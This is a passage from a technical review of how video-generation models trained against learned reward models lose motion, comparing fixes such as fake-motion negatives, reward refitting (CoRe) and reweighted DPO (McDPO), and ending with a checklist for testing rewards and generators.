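Li, Gao and colleagues removed each part in turn:

| Version of the reward model | Original scored above hold-2 | Original scored above fake motion | Rank correlation with human ratings |
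|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No fake-motion pairs | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No distillation anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The model needs the frame differences to detect hold-2, and it needs the fake-motion pairs to reject shaking. The percentages come from about 30 source videos, so 47% and 53% are consistent with guessing, and 67% might be too. The correlations come from 120 edits and have a standard error of about 0.07, so the fall to 0.40 without the anchor is probably real, but the fall to 0.49 may be chance. The full model's 0.57 also isn't clearly better than the 0.55 of the composite reward, which strongly favours stillness.

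On the VE-Bench ladders, the full model never gave a motion-reduced copy the top score. However, it may have learned to detect repeated frames rather than a loss of motion. In a hold-2 copy, every other frame difference is almost exactly zero, which is rare in natural footage and so very easy to recognise.

The smoothly slowed copy is a better test because it has no repeated frames and Li, Gao and colleagues left it out of training. The model scored the original higher than the slowed copy in 95% of cases, compared with 34% for the composite and 11% for VideoReward's motion-quality head. Some of the 95% may reflect image quality, since blending neighbouring frames can leave ghostly outlines. Still, this is the strongest evidence that a reward model can penalise slower motion.

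The scores work better for comparing versions of one clip than for comparing different clips. Some hold-2 copies scored as high as 0.98, well within the range of the originals, so no single cut-off separates copies from originals. This should matter little for GRPO, which compares clips made for the same prompt.

Fine-tuning two editing generators against this reward with DRaFT-1 raised motion by 1% on UniVideo, where the composite reward had removed most of it, and by 9% on CogVideoX-2b. But UniVideo's text-matching score (CLIP-T) didn't change (+0.00), whereas it rose by 0.05 under the composite reward. A run that hardly changed the generator would give similar results. The edits may have improved in ways that CLIP-T doesn't measure, but these figures support only the claim that motion survived. They also come from the same few videos as the earlier fine-tuning results.

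Li, Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler fix. They kept the base reward model unchanged and added a separate score for how well the edit's motion matches the source clip. This cut the capture rate from 51% to 31%, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Motion rose by 52% when they optimised the noise each clip is generated from against this reward, and by 12% when they fine-tuned the generator.

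Neither version transfers directly to text-to-video generation, where there is no source clip. The frame-difference input would work unchanged, and the altered copies take almost no effort to make, but developers would have to retrain the reward model on text-to-video preferences. Nobody seems to have published such a model yet. Developers would also want harder negatives, because flicker produces large frame differences without any movement, and the current model agreed with people on only 77% of copies with borrowed motion.

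### Refitting the reward model as the generator changes

In experiments by Su and colleagues, motion still collapsed in both runs that refitted the reward model on the generator's latest clips and used a fixed target score. Their full method, CoRe, also refits the reward model, but changes both its loss and the generator's.

In each round, the reward model scores three clips at the same noise level: a preferred real clip $x^+$, a rejected real clip $x^-$ and a clip $\hat{x}$ from the current generator. With $\ell$ for the score before the final sigmoid, the three-way loss is

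$$\mathcal{L}_R = \text{softplus}\big(\ell(\hat{x})-\ell(x^+)\big) + \tfrac12\,\text{softplus}\big(\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)\big), \qquad \text{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z).$$

Each term is a Bradley–Terry loss, since $-\log\sigma(a-b)$ equals $\text{softplus}(b-a)$. The first term alone would train a detector of generated video, which could rely on any artefact of the generator. A still clip with realistic textures might then score very well. The second term guards against this because both of its clips are real, so the model has to rank them by quality. Su and colleagues give static and unstable motion as examples of what makes a real clip a negative.

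The contribution of the static negatives is unknown. The pairs come from VideoDPO, whose labels reflect an overall automatic score, so many clips may have been rejected for reasons unrelated to motion. Su and colleagues also didn't test the method without the negatives.

The generator's loss has two new parts. One is the relative target mentioned earlier, which stopped pushing the score higher on 44% of updates. The other is a kernel anchor, which pulls the generated clip's features towards those of the preferred clip. The flow-matching loss on real video remains.

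| Training | Dynamic Degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Refitting, fixed target | 56.94 | 64.09 | 96.74 |
| Refitting, relative target | 69.44 | 65.85 | 95.88 |
| CoRe, main result | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |
| CoRe, appendix results | 81.9 and 84.7 | 61.2 and 61.5 | 91.4 and 91.2 |

The relative target kept motion near its starting level, and the kernel anchor seems to have raised it further. Longer training may also have helped, since the CoRe checkpoints are from step 600 and the two above them are from step 500. Su and colleagues suggest that the anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the paired real clip. If so, the gain depends on how much motion the training clips contain, and training on clips with little motion could reduce it.

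The gain also came with a drop in imaging quality, of 3.5 points in the main result and more than six in the appendix. Motion blur can't fully explain the drop, because imaging quality also fell on still clips, from 70.4 to 66.2. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the look of the 480p training videos.

Subject consistency normally falls somewhat when more clips move, but it also fell from 0.95 to 0.90 among moving clips alone. Larger movements would lower the score, but so would people or objects that change appearance as they move, and the metric doesn't distinguish the two.

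The appendix results are probably more reliable. They correspond to 59 and 61 moving clips out of 72, which fits Su and colleagues' count of about 60, while the main result of 86.72% doesn't correspond to a whole number of clips. The choice matters because the average of six VBench dimensions rose from 81.4 to 84.1 in the main result but ended at 81.0 and 81.4 in the appendix, no better than before training. CoRe very likely raises motion, but it's less clear that it improves the generator overall.

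The full run took only about eight GPU-hours on H100s, partly because refitting changes just a small head on top of features the generator already computes.

### Reweighting preference pairs

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the bias from DPO instead. Their method, McDPO, gives different weights to the two clips in a preference pair, depending on which moves more. For each clip, let $e$ be the current generator's prediction error minus the reference model's. The loss is

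$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(w_w e_w - w_l e_l)\big),$$

where $w$ and $l$ stand for the winner and the loser. Ordinary DPO has both weights equal to 1. McDPO uses

$$w_w = 0.5 + \sigma(d), \qquad w_l = 2 - w_w,$$

where $d$ is the winner's score for object motion minus the loser's, plus the same difference for camera motion. The scores come from Yang and colleagues' own reward model.

Suppose the winning clip of a running dog scores 2 for object motion and 2 for camera motion, and the losing clip scores 3 on both. Then $d = -2$ and $\sigma(d) \approx 0.12$, so $w_w \approx 0.62$ and $w_l \approx 1.38$. The generator therefore learns less from imitating the slow winner. If the clip with more motion had won, the two weights would be swapped.

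But the formula adds the weight it takes from the slow winner to the lively loser, so training pushes the generator away from the lively clip harder than ordinary DPO would. Moving towards the slow clip and moving away from the lively one both reduce motion, and the two weights always add up to 2. If the generator's current prediction lies halfway between the two clips, the total push towards less motion is therefore the same as without the weights. The weights may still help in other situations, but the formula alone doesn't show that they should.

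McDPO raised VideoCrafter2's Dynamic Degree from 42.50 to 43.26, whereas VideoDPO lowered it to 32.64. When the McDPO weights used only the object-motion scores, Dynamic Degree was 40.57, and with only the camera-motion scores it was 38.65. McDPO also raised VBench Total from 80.44 to 83.97, so there was no obvious loss of quality.

The comparison with VideoDPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because VideoDPO's labels come from a different scorer. Better labels might explain much of the ten-point gap. A fair control would train on Yang and colleagues' labels with both weights fixed at 1, but their motion results don't include such a control. The difference between the partial and full versions of McDPO is more relevant, but it is only 3 to 5 points, and some other numbers in the same table are inconsistent, as noted earlier.

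The controlled experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier provides better evidence for matching the amount of motion within each pair, though this reduced the gain in imaging quality.

### Rewarding motion directly

Explicit motion rewards, such as Choi and colleagues' optical-flow term, need a check against jitter and camera shake, because optical flow measures any displacement. Applying the random shifts and rotations that Li, Gao and colleagues used for fake motion to a still 480 × 832 picture would move the fastest 5% of pixels roughly 14 pixels per frame on average, above Choi and colleagues' threshold of 11.25. *SHIFT* shows a motion reward going wrong in image-to-video training, though the loss of motion it aims to repair comes from supervised fine-tuning, not a preference reward. Its short-range flow reward alone raised VBench's combined motion score from 85.89 to 91.01, but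 lowered the appearance score from 83.68 to 81.62 and moved the clips further from real video on a standard distance measure. Another reward, based on points tracked through the whole clip, is meant to stop texture flicker from passing as movement. Adding it raised Dynamic Degree from 68.54 to 75.93 in a comparison with more regularised training. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM judge instead of optical flow. The judge rates motion from 1 to 5 as one of six rewards, and another penalises clips that look like slow-motion footage. A judge can in principle ignore a shaking camera, but a five-point scale will produce many ties. Zhang and colleagues' *Reward-Forcing* has no motion term and limits the loss of motion by scoring only the last frame.

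### Checking the reward and the generator

The experiments so far suggest a fairly cheap set of checks. Before training, the aim is to find out how the reward responds to motion in clips from the generator that it will train:

1. Generate about 100 clips from prompts that call for action.
2. Make a frozen copy and a smoothly slowed copy of each clip, plus a still frame with random shake. Hold copies are less useful because a scorer can recognise the repeated frames.
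3. Count how often the reward scores the original above each copy, and count ties separately. Do this for every component and for the weighted total, since two biased heads can cancel out. A result near 50% means that the reward won't protect motion, and one well below 50% means that it favours the altered copy. Sampling error is about 10 points either way.
4. Generate eight clips for each of a few dozen prompts and check whether the slower clips in each group tend to score higher.

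A reward can pass the frozen-copy test and still suppress motion, as VideoReward did, so the generator needs its own checks during training:

1. Before the first update, generate clips for at least a couple of hundred prompts. Use the same prompts, seeds and guidance at every later check.
2. Track the average flow of the fastest 5% of pixels as well as Dynamic Degree, which misses any slowdown above its threshold. Repeat the measurement after subtracting each frame's median flow. If only the first figure holds up, the camera is probably supplying most of the motion.
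3. Check often, because motion can collapse within 50 steps, as it did in one of the runs by Su and colleagues.
4. Treat rising consistency and smoothness scores as a warning if flow is falling. If flow is rising, watch some of the clips for shake and flicker.
5. Decide in advance how much loss of motion is acceptable, and save enough checkpoints to return to the last one within that limit.
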